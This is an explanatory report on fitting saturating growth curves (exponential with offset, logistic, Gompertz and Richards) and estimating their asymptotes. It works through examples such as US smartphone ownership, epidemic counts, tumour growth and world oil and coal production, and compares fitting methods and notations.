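# Saturating growth curves for bounded forecasts: how exponential, logistic, Gompertz and Richards models are fitted and how their asymptotes are estimated

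## Series that approach a limit, and the terms used to describe them

A saturating growth curve is a formula for a quantity that changes quickly for a time and then levels off. Forecasters fit these curves to series that cannot rise or fall forever, such as market shares, total cases in an epidemic, test scores and running records. The four most common are the exponential with offset, logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves. The exponential with offset slows from the start, while the other three typically trace an S, speeding up before they slow.

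Smartphone ownership in the United States is a good example because the series now looks nearly complete. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) gives the share of adults who owned a smartphone in each of its surveys since 2011. Selected figures follow.

| Survey date | Adults who own a smartphone |
| --- | --- |
| May 2011 | 35% |
| May 2013 | 56% |
| July 2015 | 68% |
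| November 2016 | 77% |
| January 2018 | 77% |
| February 2019 | 81% |
| February 2021 | 85% |
| September 2023 | 90% |
| June 2024 | 91% |
| June 2025 | 91% |
| June 2026 | 91% |

Forecasters usually want to know where such a series will level off and when it will reach a given level. The technology analyst Horace Dediu addressed both questions for smartphone adoption in the United States. On his site Asymco, *when will smartphones reach saturation in the us* (2012) put the ceiling for individuals somewhere above 80% and the date of saturation between 2017 and 2019. By the end of 2013, he had used a logistic curve to predict that adoption would reach 90% in February 2017, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Market Share Expected to Hit 68% in the United States* (2013).

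In Pew's series, ownership passed 80% between January 2018 and February 2019, inside Dediu's first window, but did not reach 90% until September 2023. The series is not quite a fair test of the second forecast, which was based on figures from the measurement firm comScore that ran well above Pew's. Asymco's *how close to saturation is the smartphone* (2014) cites a comScore share of 68.8% for spring 2014, when Pew's figures were between 55% and 59%. The date at which ownership reaches a given level therefore depends a good deal on who is counted, even before a curve is fitted.

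### Why growth slows

Growth of this kind needs something that multiplies and something that runs out. Smartphone owners make smartphones more visible and more useful to others, which creates new owners, but the supply of people without one shrinks. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a paper on the poor forecasting record of S-shaped curves, write both parts into one equation:

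y′ = k · H(y) · y

Here y is the present size of the quantity, y′ is its gain per unit of time, and k is a constant. H is the damping function, which falls from 1 when y is tiny to 0 as y approaches its limit, L. While H is close to 1, the quantity grows exponentially at rate k. When H has dropped to 0.5, each existing unit adds half as many new ones as it did at the start.

The meaning of H depends on the subject. In an epidemic, where y is the number of people infected so far, H is the share of the population that is neither immune nor isolated and so can still be infected. In a market, it is the share of eventual buyers who have not yet bought. In a population, it is the unused part of the land and food. Elitzur (2022), in *A General Description of Growth Trends*, gives the example of apple seeds brought to an empty island. The trees multiply at a steady rate until they begin to crowd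 one another, and from then on their increasing number slows their growth.

The simplest choice is to let H fall in a straight line as y rises, H = 1 − y/L, which produces the logistic curve. Suppose ownership of a product has a ceiling of 90% and k is 0.4 a year. At 9% ownership, H is 0.9 and ownership grows by about 3.2 percentage points a year. At 45%, H is 0.5 and growth is 9 points a year. At 81%, H is 0.1 and growth is back to about 3.2 points a year.

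Three terms describe this curve. The *asymptote*, L, is the level that the curve approaches but never reaches, here 90%. The *inflection point*, t0, is the time when the curve rises fastest, which for the logistic is when it reaches half the asymptote. The *rate constant*, k, sets how fast the remaining gap to the asymptote closes late in the curve. In the logistic, k also sets the initial percentage growth rate. Other curves can have different early and late rates, in which case "rate constant" refers to the late one.

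Unlike growth in points, percentage growth in the example falls throughout, from 36% a year to 20% and then to 4%. The statistician Udny Yule drew a check from this in a 1925 address: if a population's percentage growth is steadily rising, the population is not following a simple logistic curve. Shulman (1997), *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints part of the address.

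The straight line for H is a convenience. Pierre-François Verhulst, the Belgian mathematician who first wrote down the logistic equation, remarked that one could make endless hypotheses about how growth weakens and that this was the simplest. Sandberg and colleagues require only that H decline from 1 to 0 and that the product H(y)·y have a single peak, which marks the inflection point. H will be curved for a market made up of several groups with different tastes, and for an epidemic in a population where some people have many more contacts than others. The standard Gompertz curve does not meet the first condition because, as *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* points out in discussing tumour models, its growth rate has no upper bound when the tumour is very small.

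Writers differ on how much a good fit proves about the mechanism behind a series. Theodore Modis, a consultant who by his own count had fitted more than 15,000 logistic curves, prefers to see a well-defined "species" competing for a limited resource, but accepts a close fit over a large section of the curve as an argument in itself (*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, 2007). The biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed were stricter. In the 1920 paper that made the logistic famous, they wrote that fitting a curve to raw data cannot by itself demonstrate the law behind it. Their position is safer for forecasting. Elitzur describes a family of curves whose percentage growth declines steadily but that rise without limit. One of them eventually grows roughly as the square root of time, so each further doubling takes about three times as long as the series has already run from its turning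 point. A forecaster who sees only the slowdown could easily mistake such a series for one with a ceiling.

### Ceilings and floors

An asymptote that a series approaches from below is a *ceiling*, and one that it approaches from above is a *floor*. Hatfield (2026), in *From cash to credit, how Americans’ payment methods have changed*, reports that the share of Americans who use cash for all or almost all of their purchases in a typical week fell from 24% in 2015 to 12% in 2026. The same mathematics applies in both directions, since the share who do *not* use cash this much rose from 76% to 88%. The floor may be zero, or it may be the few per cent who will never give up cash.

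That uncertainty affects percentages in general. A share cannot exceed 100% or fall below 0%, and such a limit, known from outside the series, is an *external ceiling* (or floor). If the forecaster is confident that the series will approach that limit, the asymptote can be fixed there, which leaves one fewer number to estimate. Often, though, the external ceiling only rules out asymptotes above it. In explaining why adoption levels off, Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* notes that some people will never own a smartphone. Pew finds that 98% of adults have a cellphone of some kind. As long as everyone with a smartphone counts as a cellphone owner, 98% is a tighter bound on smartphone ownership than 100%, but it is still seven points above the latest reading.

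Smartphone ownership might also have a ceiling that moves, whereas all four standard curves assume a fixed L. In 2026 ownership stood at 97% among adults under 50 and at 79% among those aged 65 or over. If people keep their phones as they age, the national share could rise slowly for years after the fitted curve has flattened.

Other series have a limit that isn't known in advance. The eventual sales of a new product and the number of people an outbreak will infect are both limited, but the size of the population is usually far too high a bound to be much help. Forecasters then have to estimate the asymptote from the shape of the data, which causes most of the difficulties with saturating curves.

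### Readings that miss the curve

If a series followed a logistic curve exactly, three readings would determine the curve's three parameters. Real readings scatter around any curve, and this scatter is called *noise*. Some noise is measurement error. Pew's 2026 survey of 5,511 adults has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, so three readings of 91% in a row are compatible with a true share that is still rising slowly. Accurate counts can also be noisy, because what matters for fitting a curve is how far each reading lies from the trend. Modis gives the example of the Nobel prizes, where the count was zero in several years of the Second World War. Those zeros are correct, but they lie far below the trend.

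Noise in this sense is assumed to be random, so it does not include the effect of a change in survey method. Pew surveyed people by phone until 2021 and by web and mail in 2023, and the share rose by five points between those two readings. Some of that rise may come from the switch, but fitting a curve to the readings would count all of it as growth.

A *residual* is the gap between a reading and the fitted curve. If the curve passes through 83% in February 2021, Pew's 85% has a residual of +2 points. *Least squares*, the most common way to fit a curve, chooses the parameter values that make the sum of the squared residuals smallest. Squaring gives large residuals more weight. Residuals of 1, −2 and 1 give a sum of 6, while residuals of 0, 0 and 3 give 9, even though the second curve goes exactly through two of the three readings.

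That rule implicitly makes three assumptions, which King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) list in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*: the errors are independent of one another, they follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and their typical size is the same everywhere along the curve. Epidemic case counts usually violate the last assumption, because a week with 1,000 cases will miss the trend by more than a week with 10.

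*Likelihood* lets the forecaster change the assumptions. The forecaster specifies how readings are assumed to scatter, then calculates how probable the actual readings would be under a given set of parameter values. That probability (or probability density, for measurements on a continuous scale) is the likelihood of those values, and the best-fitting curve is the one with the highest likelihood. When the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, maximum likelihood and least squares give the same curve.

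Either method gives a single best value for the asymptote, which is of little use without a range. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built by a procedure that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the data were collected repeatedly. The percentage matters as much as the width. Modis complains that forecasters who quote an error of ±10% usually mean a 68% interval, which misses the true value about one time in three. The stated percentage is also correct only if the assumptions behind the interval hold. Researchers can check this by simulating data from a known curve and measuring how often the intervals contain the true value, which is called coverage.

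### Running totals or yearly values

Many series can be reported either per period or as a running total, such as a company's sales each year or its total sales since it was founded. An S-curve fitted to the yearly sales makes a very different forecast from one fitted to the running total.

Modis decides whether to fit a curve to a running total or to the figure for each period by asking which quantity has a limit. A new product has a limited number of buyers, so its cumulative sales approach a ceiling while its yearly sales rise, peak and decline. The Earth's population is already a stock, so adding up each year's figure would make no sense. Microsoft could be treated either way. If the company is a lasting institution, its revenue should climb to a plateau and stay there, so the curve should be fitted to the quarterly figures. If it is a passing phenomenon, like a product on a longer timescale,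 its total lifetime revenue has a ceiling and its quarterly revenue must eventually shrink towards zero. Modis fitted both curves to inflation-corrected revenue in 2007. The fits could not decide between the two readings, but he preferred the second because of his view of what kind of thing Microsoft is, and he judged that its niche could well be half full. On a logistic, the total grows fastest at the halfway point, so quarterly revenue would have been near its peak. Microsoft's revenue has grown several-fold since. Modis had allowed for an exception if the company changed so much that it became a different "species", and a defender could say that cloud computing was such a change, but an exception that broad makes the forecast hard to fault.

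Using cumulative data also raises a statistical problem. Sandberg and colleagues say in a footnote that working with the cumulative curve is nearly always better in practice, because the calculations are more stable. King and colleagues say never to fit a model to accumulated data, because errors accumulate along with the cases. If health workers count 50 people too many in the third week, every later total is 50 too high. The errors are then no longer independent, and the running total looks much smoother than the process that produced it.

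King and colleagues tested the effect of using cumulative counts by simulating 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitting the same model to weekly and to cumulative counts. They were estimating the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. The estimates were about right on average with either kind of data, but with cumulative counts, intervals meant to contain the true value 99% of the time contained it only about 25% of the time. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, found a similar pattern in published work on the 2014 epidemic. The median interval was about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts than in models fitted to weekly or similar data. That comparison covers only 16 estimates, from models that also differed in other ways, so the simulation is the better evidence.

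A forecaster can follow both pieces of advice by assuming that the total saturates but fitting the weekly or yearly figures, comparing each one with the amount the S-curve gains over the same period. This keeps Modis's ceiling and avoids carrying old errors forward. Pew's smartphone series doesn't have this problem, because although ownership builds up over time, each reading comes from a fresh survey, so a bad sample in one year doesn't affect the next reading.

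### Where the curves came from

The Gompertz curve is the oldest of the three S-shaped curves. It comes from the work of Benjamin Gompertz, an actuary who showed in 1825 that mortality rises exponentially over much of adult life (Kirkwood, 2015, *Deciphering death*). Forecasters began using it only in the 1920s, for such things as tobacco sales and the demand for cars (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017, *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*). Verhulst published his equation for population growth in 1838 and named the curve "logistic" in 1845. It was then forgotten until Pearl and Reed derived it independently in 1920 while studying the population of the United States. The fourth parameter came into common use with Richards (1959), *A Flexible Growth Function for Empirical Use*, although Ludwig von Bertalanffy had used much the same function in the 1930s, according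 to UNBC's *Growth-curve Explorer*.

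## The four curves and how they are related

Each curve can be written in two forms. The first is a differential equation, which gives the growth per unit of time, y′, when the quantity is y. The second is the solution of that equation, which gives y at any time t. As before, L is the asymptote, t0 the time of the inflection point and k the rate constant. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and ln is the natural logarithm, its inverse.

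### Three curves with three parameters

In the exponential with offset, growth is proportional to the gap that remains:

y′ = k·(L − y)

y = L − A·exp(−kt)

A is the gap at time zero. If k is 0.4 a year, the gap shrinks by a third every year and halves every 1.7 years, whether it is 60 points or 6. Growth is fastest at the start, so the curve has no inflection point. According to Heinen's guide for crop scientists, *Analytical growth equations and their Genstat 5 equivalents* (1999), the rule comes from chemistry, where it describes a simple irreversible reaction. Crop scientists call it the "monomolecular" or "Mitscherlich" curve.

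In the logistic, growth depends on the present size as well as on the gap:

y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L)

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

As before, early growth is exponential at rate k. Near the top, where y is almost equal to L, the rule becomes that of the exponential with offset, also at rate k. The two halves of the curve are mirror images, so y takes 2.2/k to climb from 10% of L to the inflection point at 50%, and the same time to climb from there to 90%. With k at 0.4 a year, each climb takes 5.5 years. Elitzur notes that this symmetry conflicts with much of the data on the spread of innovations, the field where the logistic has had some of its best-known successes.

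The Gompertz curve has a logarithm where the logistic has a straight line:

y′ = k·y·ln(L/y)

y = L·exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

The Gompertz curve is asymmetric, with its inflection point at L/e, about 37% of the asymptote L. It takes a time of 0.83/k to rise from 10% of L to the inflection point and another 2.25/k to reach 90%.

Dividing y′ by y gives the percentage growth rate, which for the Gompertz is k·exp(−k(t − t0)). This rate falls by the same fraction in every period from the start, so the Gompertz has no initial phase of constant percentage growth. If k is 0.2 a year, the rate is 20% a year at the inflection point. Five years earlier it was 54%, and ten years earlier it was 148%, when the curve stood at 0.06% of its asymptote. The rate rises without limit further back in time, which did not match the tumour experiments in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable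 models using simple surrogates*. The paper therefore uses a "bounded" Gompertz, in which the tumour's radius grows exponentially until it reaches 1/e of its maximum, and then its growth slows.

Heinen derives the Gompertz curve without assuming any crowding. Growth is proportional to size, but the proportionality factor decays with time, for instance because the plant is ageing. The solution is the same curve, and some algebra turns the ageing rule into the one given above, where growth depends only on size. *More on the growth equations*, a web page on how the family fits together, points out that any growth curve can be produced by infinitely many differential equations. Even a perfect fit to a Gompertz curve would therefore not show whether growth slowed because the quantity was large or because it was old. The difference could matter a great deal to a forecaster, since extra room would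 allow more growth only in the first case.

### The Richards curve contains the other three

The Richards curve adds the shape parameter, ν:

y′ = (k/ν)·y·[1 − (y/L)^ν]

y = L·[1 + ν·exp(−k(t − t0))]^(−1/ν)

Setting ν = 1 turns both lines into the logistic. Setting ν = −1 changes the outer exponent to +1 and gives y = L − L·exp(−k(t − t0)), which is the exponential with offset, with A = L·exp(k·t0). In this one case, t0 is the time at which the curve leaves zero rather than an inflection point.

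The Richards formula would divide by zero at ν = 0, but it approaches the Gompertz curve as ν gets close to 0. This follows from the limit used for continuous compound interest, in which (1 + νx)^(1/ν) approaches exp(x). If x is exp(−k(t − t0)), the Richards formula therefore approaches L·exp(−x), the Gompertz formula. The differential equation also approaches its Gompertz form, because [1 − (y/L)^ν]/ν approaches ln(L/y). When y is half of L, the first expression is 0.670 for ν = 0.1 and 0.691 for ν = 0.01, and the logarithm is 0.693.

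Heinen also shows that the whole family is a single curve drawn on different scales. Raising both sides of the Richards formula to the power −ν gives

y^(−ν) = L^(−ν)·[1 + ν·exp(−k(t − t0))]

so y^(−ν) follows an exponential with offset. For the logistic this means that 1/y closes its gap to 1/L by the same fraction in every period. For the Gompertz, ln y does the same with its gap to ln L.

The height of the inflection point follows from the differential equation. Growth is fastest where y·[1 − (y/L)^ν] is largest. Setting the derivative of that expression to zero gives 1 − (1 + ν)·(y/L)^ν = 0, and hence

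y/L = (1 + ν)^(−1/ν)

The height depends only on ν. For the logistic it is 1/2, and as ν tends to 0 it tends to 1/e. The table gives the height for other values of ν, along with the growth rates at the two ends of the curve.

| ν | Curve | Inflection point, as % of L | Percentage growth rate when y is tiny | Rate at which the last gap closes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | Exponential with offset | none | no upper limit | k |
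| −0.5 | | 25% | no upper limit | k |
| 0 | Gompertz | 37% | no upper limit | k |
| 0.5 | | 44% | 2k | k |
| 1 | Logistic | 50% | k | k |
| 2 | | 58% | k/2 | k |
| 10 | | 79% | k/10 | k |

At very large values of ν, the curve is close to exponential growth that stops abruptly at the upper limit. Porthiyas, Nussey and colleagues (2023) treat this "capped exponential" as a separate model in *A closer look at parameter identifiability*, a study of tumour growth in mice.

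Some authors have tried to give ν a biological meaning, beyond its effect on the curve's shape. Cufaro Petroni, De Martino and De Siena (2020), in *Logistic and θ-logistic models in population dynamics*, model a population with a fixed supply of resources, which it uses first to survive and then to grow. If every individual needs the same amount to survive, a population at half its maximum has half the supply left for growth, and the result is the logistic. If survival takes up a share (y/L)^ν of the supply, a population at half its maximum has 75% left when ν is 2 and 29% when ν is 0.5. Martinez, González and Terçariol (2008), in *Continuous growth models in terms of generalized logarithm and exponential functions*, model cells that inhibit one another's growth. If the inhibition is equally strong at any distance, the cells follow a logistic. If it weakens with distance in a particular way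 that depends on the geometry of the cell mass, they follow a Gompertz.

These accounts explain how different values of ν could arise, but they are not much help in choosing one for a market or an epidemic. In *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of COVID-19 outbreak severity*, Xydas and Kostas (2020) fitted Richards curves to the first wave of the pandemic. They acknowledge that the exponent seems to have no direct epidemiological counterpart, although earlier work had linked it indirectly to a standard model of transmission. In practice, forecasters have to either assume a value for ν or estimate it from data that often cannot determine it precisely.

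### Early growth and the final approach

That assumption matters because ν links the two ends of the curve. Take a positive ν and suppose first that y is a tiny fraction of L. Then (y/L)^ν is close to zero, the square bracket in the differential equation is close to 1, and what remains is

y′ ≈ (k/ν)·y

The quantity grows exponentially at rate k/ν. Now suppose that y is almost at L, with a small gap g = L − y. In that case (y/L)^ν = (1 − g/L)^ν, which is close to 1 − ν·g/L. The bracket is therefore close to ν·g/L, the two ν's cancel, and

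y′ ≈ k·g

The gap closes at rate k. The solution given by Cufaro Petroni and colleagues shows the same thing in different notation. Their early growth rate is ω, and the decaying term shrinks at rate θω as the curve levels off, where θ is their symbol for ν.

A forecaster can estimate k/ν, the early growth rate, from early data, but can estimate k, the rate of the final approach, only by knowing or assuming ν. Fitting a logistic curve assumes that ν is 1, which makes the two rates equal.

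The next table shows how much this matters for three curves that have the same asymptote, L, and start out growing at 40% a year. It counts years from when each curve passes 1% of L.

| Level reached, as % of L | ν = 0.5 | ν = 1 (logistic) | ν = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.1 years | 6.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 50% | 15.4 years | 11.5 years | 10.1 years |
| 90% | 25.6 years | 17.0 years | 13.3 years |
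| 99% | 37.4 years | 23.0 years | 16.4 years |

The curves with ν = 1 (the logistic) and ν = 2 take almost the same time to climb from 1% to 10% of the asymptote, and with ordinary noise nobody could tell them apart over that stretch. Yet the curve with ν = 2 reaches 99% more than six years before the logistic. The curve with ν = 0.5 can be distinguished earlier, because its growth has already slowed from 40% to 36% a year at the 1% mark. It closes the last gap slowly and reaches 99% more than 14 years after the logistic. These timings differ even though all three curves have the same asymptote, which a real forecaster would also have to estimate.

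For a Richards curve, the damping function H of Sandberg and colleagues is 1 − (y/L)^ν, and it is straight only when ν is 1. Other values of ν make it curve, but only in one particular way, so even a correct estimate of ν would not remove the problem entirely.

For the Gompertz too, early data can give the speed of the final approach only if the series follows that curve throughout. Percentage growth on a Gompertz curve falls at rate k from the start, and k also sets the speed of the final approach, so a few early growth rates would be enough to calculate both. But a steady fall in percentage growth over a few years shows only how the series behaves at that stage, and the forecaster is assuming that the formula holds for the rest.

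### Starting levels above zero, and floors

The three S-shaped curves, as written so far, start from zero. Many series do not. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a person who knows nothing will score about 25%. To allow for a lower level B, the forecaster squeezes the curve into the space between B and L:

y = B + (L − B)·F(t)

Here F(t) is any of the S-shaped curves with its asymptote set to 1. The exponential with offset doesn't need this addition, because A already lets it start at any value.

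The inflection heights now apply to the rise above B rather than to the whole level. If scores go from 25% to a ceiling of 95%, a logistic has its inflection point at 60%, halfway up the rise, and a Gompertz has it at about 51%. Yule's check, that percentage growth should never rise on a simple logistic, must also use the excess over B. Scores of 26%, 27% and 29% grow by about 4% and then 7%, even though the excess over 25% doubles each time.

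Tjørve and Tjørve list two easily confused versions of the Gompertz with a lower level. The form used here has the upper asymptote as a parameter. The other is B + C·exp(−exp(−k(t − t0))), where B is the lower level, C is the height of the rise, and the ceiling is B + C. Genstat, the statistics program that Heinen discusses, uses the second form. In the test example it would report B = 25 and C = 70, so a reader who took 70 for the ceiling, which is 95, would be 25 points too low.

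For a series that falls from an upper level U to a floor L, the simplest approach is to turn the curve upside down:

y = U − (U − L)·F(t)

The exponential with offset becomes y = L + A·exp(−kt). In each case the distance fallen so far follows the original curve, so everything said about the approach to a ceiling, including the meaning of k, also applies to the approach to a floor.

A second way to make an S-curve fall is to run it backwards in time by changing the sign of k. The logistic is symmetric, so this gives the same curve as turning it upside down, but the Gompertz gives a different one. For a series that falls from 80 to a floor of 20, the upside-down Gompertz is steepest at about 58, after 37% of the fall, and then has a long tail. The backwards Gompertz is steepest at about 42, after 63% of the fall, and closes the remaining gap at an ever faster percentage rate. A report that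 a Gompertz fits a declining series should therefore state which version was used. The upside-down version is the natural choice for a forecaster who expects progress towards the floor to keep slowing.

### Why published parameters do not match

Authors write the Richards curve in several incompatible ways, so a value of ν or k from one paper can't safely be used in another. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* uses the same formula as this report with different letters, and Heinen's formula is equivalent. Many others differ in what the rate parameter measures, which value of the shape parameter gives which curve shape, or both.

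Versions of the Richards differential equation differ most often in whether they divide by ν. *Mathematical modelling and uncertainty quantification for analysis of biphasic coral reef recovery* (2024) keeps the division but notes that most presentations omit it because the rate parameter can absorb it. Cufaro Petroni and colleagues omit it, so their rate parameter is the early growth rate instead of the late one. In their form, letting ν go to 0 gives the Gompertz curve only if the rate parameter grows in proportion to 1/ν. If the rate parameter is held fixed, growth stops in that limit.

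Porthiyas and colleagues show how this affects a real fit. Using tumour measurements from ten mice, they fixed the shape parameter at a series of values and found the best-fitting rate for each. Without the division, the rate grew without bound as the shape approached the Gompertz. With it, the rate approached a finite value at the Gompertz end but grew without bound as the curve approached the capped exponential at the other end. The estimated asymptote and initial tumour size changed smoothly throughout. They propose dividing by the shape parameter only when it is below 1, which keeps the rate finite at both ends but adds another version of the model to the literature.

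Other papers number the shapes differently. In *Insight into Genome-Wide Associations of Growth Trajectories*, the shape parameter is 1 for the Gompertz and 2 for the logistic. *A general Richards family growth curve fit in European livestock* uses the same numbering but defines the rate as the slope at the inflection point, relative to the asymptote. In *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (Di Crescenzo, Paraggio and Torres-Ruiz, 2024), the shape parameter is 1/ν, so the curve approaches the Gompertz as the parameter goes to infinity, and k is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction left after one period of decay. The table shows how the same curve, with ν = 0.5 and k = 0.4 a year, would appear in each notation.

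| Notation | Shape parameter | Rate parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heinen, and the formulas above | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Cufaro Petroni and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| *Insight into Genome-Wide Associations of Growth Trajectories* | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| *A general Richards family growth curve fit in European livestock* | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Di Crescenzo and colleagues | 2 | 0.67 |

The meaning of the time parameter can also vary. Xydas and Kostas leave out the ν that multiplies the exponential in the solution, so their time parameter marks the inflection point only when ν is 1. Otherwise the inflection point is shifted by |ln(ν)|/k, earlier if ν is above 1 and later if it is below 1. They allowed ν to be as low as 0.05 in their fits. With that value and k at 0.1 a day, an outbreak would peak 30 days after the date given by the time parameter.

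Like the symbols, the names of the curves vary between papers. In the genetics paper, "Bertalanffy" refers to the exponential with offset. Martinez and colleagues use it for a curve that corresponds to ν = −1/3, which, unlike the exponential, has an inflection point, at about 30% of the asymptote.

The rate constants of the three-parameter curves are not directly comparable either, even when everyone uses the same formulas. At its steepest, a logistic curve grows by k·L/4 per unit of time and a Gompertz curve by k·L/e, which is about 47% faster for the same k. Tjørve and Tjørve find that very many authors call the Gompertz k the "relative growth rate" at the inflection point. That is correct if the rate is relative to the present size. Tjørve and Tjørve take it as relative to the asymptote, which makes it k/e, so a k of 0.2 means growth of 7.4% of L per unit of time at that point. Their companion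 paper, *A proposed family of Unified models for sigmoidal growth* (2017), rewrites the whole family so that each parameter measures the same thing in every curve. The livestock paper follows that scheme.

Comparing rate constants across models can be misleading, as Heinen's example of the dry weight of lettuce heads shows. The logistic and Gompertz curves are fitted to the same plants, and their maximum growth rates are similar, at 0.96 and 0.88 grams a day. Yet k is 0.205 a day in the logistic fit and 0.115 in the Gompertz fit, which could be misread as growth nearly twice as fast. The asymptotes, 18.8 and 20.8 grams, differ enough to matter to a forecaster. The maximum growth rate, the asymptote, and the date and height of the inflection point mean the same thing in any notation, so a reader should work them out before comparing published curves.

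## How the curves are fitted

### Three equally spaced readings

Without noise, three readings determine a three-parameter curve, and if they are equally spaced in time, a short formula gives the asymptote. On an exponential with offset, the gap to the asymptote shrinks by the same fraction in every period. For readings y1, y2 and y3, this means

(L − y2)/(L − y1) = (L − y3)/(L − y2)

so (L − y2)² = (L − y1)·(L − y3). Multiplying out cancels the L² terms and leaves

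L = (y1·y3 − y2²) / (y1 + y3 − 2·y2)

For example, readings of 50, 70 and 80 at times 0, 1 and 2 give a numerator of 4,000 − 4,900 = −900 and a denominator of 130 − 140 = −10, so L is 90. The gaps between the readings and L are 40, 20 and 10, each half the one before.

The formula also works for the other two curves, because ln y on a Gompertz curve and 1/y on a logistic curve both follow an exponential with offset. The logarithms of the readings are 3.912, 4.248 and 4.382. Putting them into the formula gives ln L = 4.470, so the Gompertz asymptote is 87.3. The reciprocals are 0.02000, 0.01429 and 0.01250, which give 1/L = 0.01169 and a logistic asymptote of 85.6. All three curves pass exactly through the readings, as does a Richards curve with ν = 2, whose asymptote is 84.3, so the readings alone cannot determine which asymptote to use.

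The next table keeps the first two readings at 50 and 70 and changes only the last.

| Last reading | Exponential with offset | Gompertz | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 85.6 |
| 84 | 116.7 | 104.2 | 98.0 |
| 90 | none | 188.9 | 140.0 |

The estimates move so much because the denominator is the difference between two rises, here 10 − 20, and a small error in any reading can change it a lot. If the last reading is 90, the series has gained 20 points in each period, so the denominator is zero and the exponential has no asymptote. The S-shaped curves still have asymptotes at 90, because percentage growth has slowed from 40% to 29%, but not at 98, where growth is 40% in both periods. For a last reading above 90, the exponential formula gives a number that isn't a ceiling. At 95 it gives −30, the level that an accelerating curve approaches backwards in time.

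Before computers, forecasters tried to remove some of the noise first. A lecture summary from CEC, India's Consortium for Educational Communication, describes drawing a freehand trend line and taking the three points from it, or averaging neighbouring readings. When the points are unequally spaced, Cook (2025), in *Fitting a double exponential function to three points*, eliminates two of the three parameters and uses a computer to solve the remaining equation for the rate. Cook suggests using the result as a first guess when fitting a longer series.

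### Turning the curve into a straight line

With more readings than parameters, a fit can average out some of the noise. The oldest methods do this with a ruler or a linear regression. Once L is fixed, each of the three simpler curves becomes a straight line in time:

- Exponential with offset: ln(L − y) = ln A − k·t
- Gompertz: ln(ln(L/y)) = −k·(t − t0)
- Logistic: ln(L/y − 1) = −k·(t − t0)

The slope gives k, and for the two S-shaped curves the line crosses zero at t0. If L is a known external ceiling, the fit is finished. If not, the forecaster can try a range of values for L. For each value, they fit the line, convert it back into a curve and add up the squared residuals on the original scale, then choose the L with the smallest sum. Comparing residuals from the straight lines would be misleading, because changing L changes the transformed readings.

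Jones and Willms (2018) scanned in this way in *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* to fit a logistic to the world's cumulative oil production up to 2016, and found a best L of 1,922.5 billion barrels. In *Estimating long-term world coal production with logit and probit transforms*, Rutledge used related transformations to estimate the world's total coal production, past and future, at 680 billion tonnes. Fits made with the data available in each year from 1995 to 2009 gave fairly steady totals, between 653 and 749 billion tonnes, though this doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

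The transformation exaggerates noise near the ceiling. USDA's *Certain Nonlinear Functions* (1963), a handbook by the economist Richard Day, fits an exponential with offset to oat yields, with the dose of nitrogen fertiliser in place of time. Day set the ceiling by eye at 68.1 bushels. Three successive yields of 66.5, 68.0 and 66.6 bushels are 1.6, 0.1 and 1.5 below that ceiling, and the natural logarithms of those gaps are 0.5, −2.3 and 0.4. A yield only about 1.5 bushels above its neighbours became an extreme outlier, and Day left it out of the regression. If a reading is above the assumed ceiling, the gap is negative and has no logarithm. The scan therefore can't consider any L below the highest reading, even though noise can easily push a reading above the true ceiling.

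Day's second method does not need a value for L in advance. On an exponential with offset, each reading is a weighted average of the previous reading and the asymptote:

next y = q·y + (1 − q)·L

where q is the fraction of the gap that survives one period. The forecaster plots each reading against the one before, fits a line, and divides its intercept by 1 − q to get L. For the Gompertz the same steps apply to ln y, and for the logistic to 1/y. With only three readings, this is the three-point formula again.

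The method failed badly on one of Day's own examples, an index of the machinery used on American farms. The index rose from 44 in 1933 to 138 in 1957 and had almost stopped growing, yet the Gompertz fit put the ceiling at about 906. The plot of transformed readings showed no obvious problem, since they lay close to a straight line. But the line's slope was 0.9813, and the last step divided by one minus the slope, which was only 0.0187. A slope lower by 0.01 would have reduced the ceiling to about 390. Day attributed the failure to the shape of the curve, because the index rose gradually and then levelled off abruptly, while a Gompertz curve has a long, slow approach to its ceiling. An exponential with offset, fitted only to the years from 1947, gave a more believable ceiling of 140.9.

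Noise also biases this method because each error appears on both axes. The errors tend to flatten the line, which lowers q and, in a rising series, also lowers the estimated ceiling.

### Growth rate against level

Another straight line comes directly from the logistic's differential equation. Dividing both sides by y gives

y′/y = k·(1 − y/L)

so percentage growth falls in a straight line as the level rises. The line starts at k when y is zero and reaches zero growth when y equals L. A forecaster can fit a line to the points so far and extend it until it meets the horizontal axis. Oil forecasters call this *Hubbert linearisation*, after the geologist M. King Hubbert. They plot each year's production, divided by cumulative production, against cumulative production. A Gompertz curve gives a straight line if the horizontal axis shows ln y, and an exponential with offset does so if the vertical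 axis shows growth in points.

Jones and Willms also applied Hubbert linearisation to the oil data and estimated L at 1,740 billion barrels, about 180 billion below the estimate from the scan. Both methods fitted a logistic to the same production history, so the difference comes from how they weight the errors. Neither estimate was a credible total, because by 2016 the world had extracted 1,423 billion barrels and had another 1,707 billion in proven reserves.

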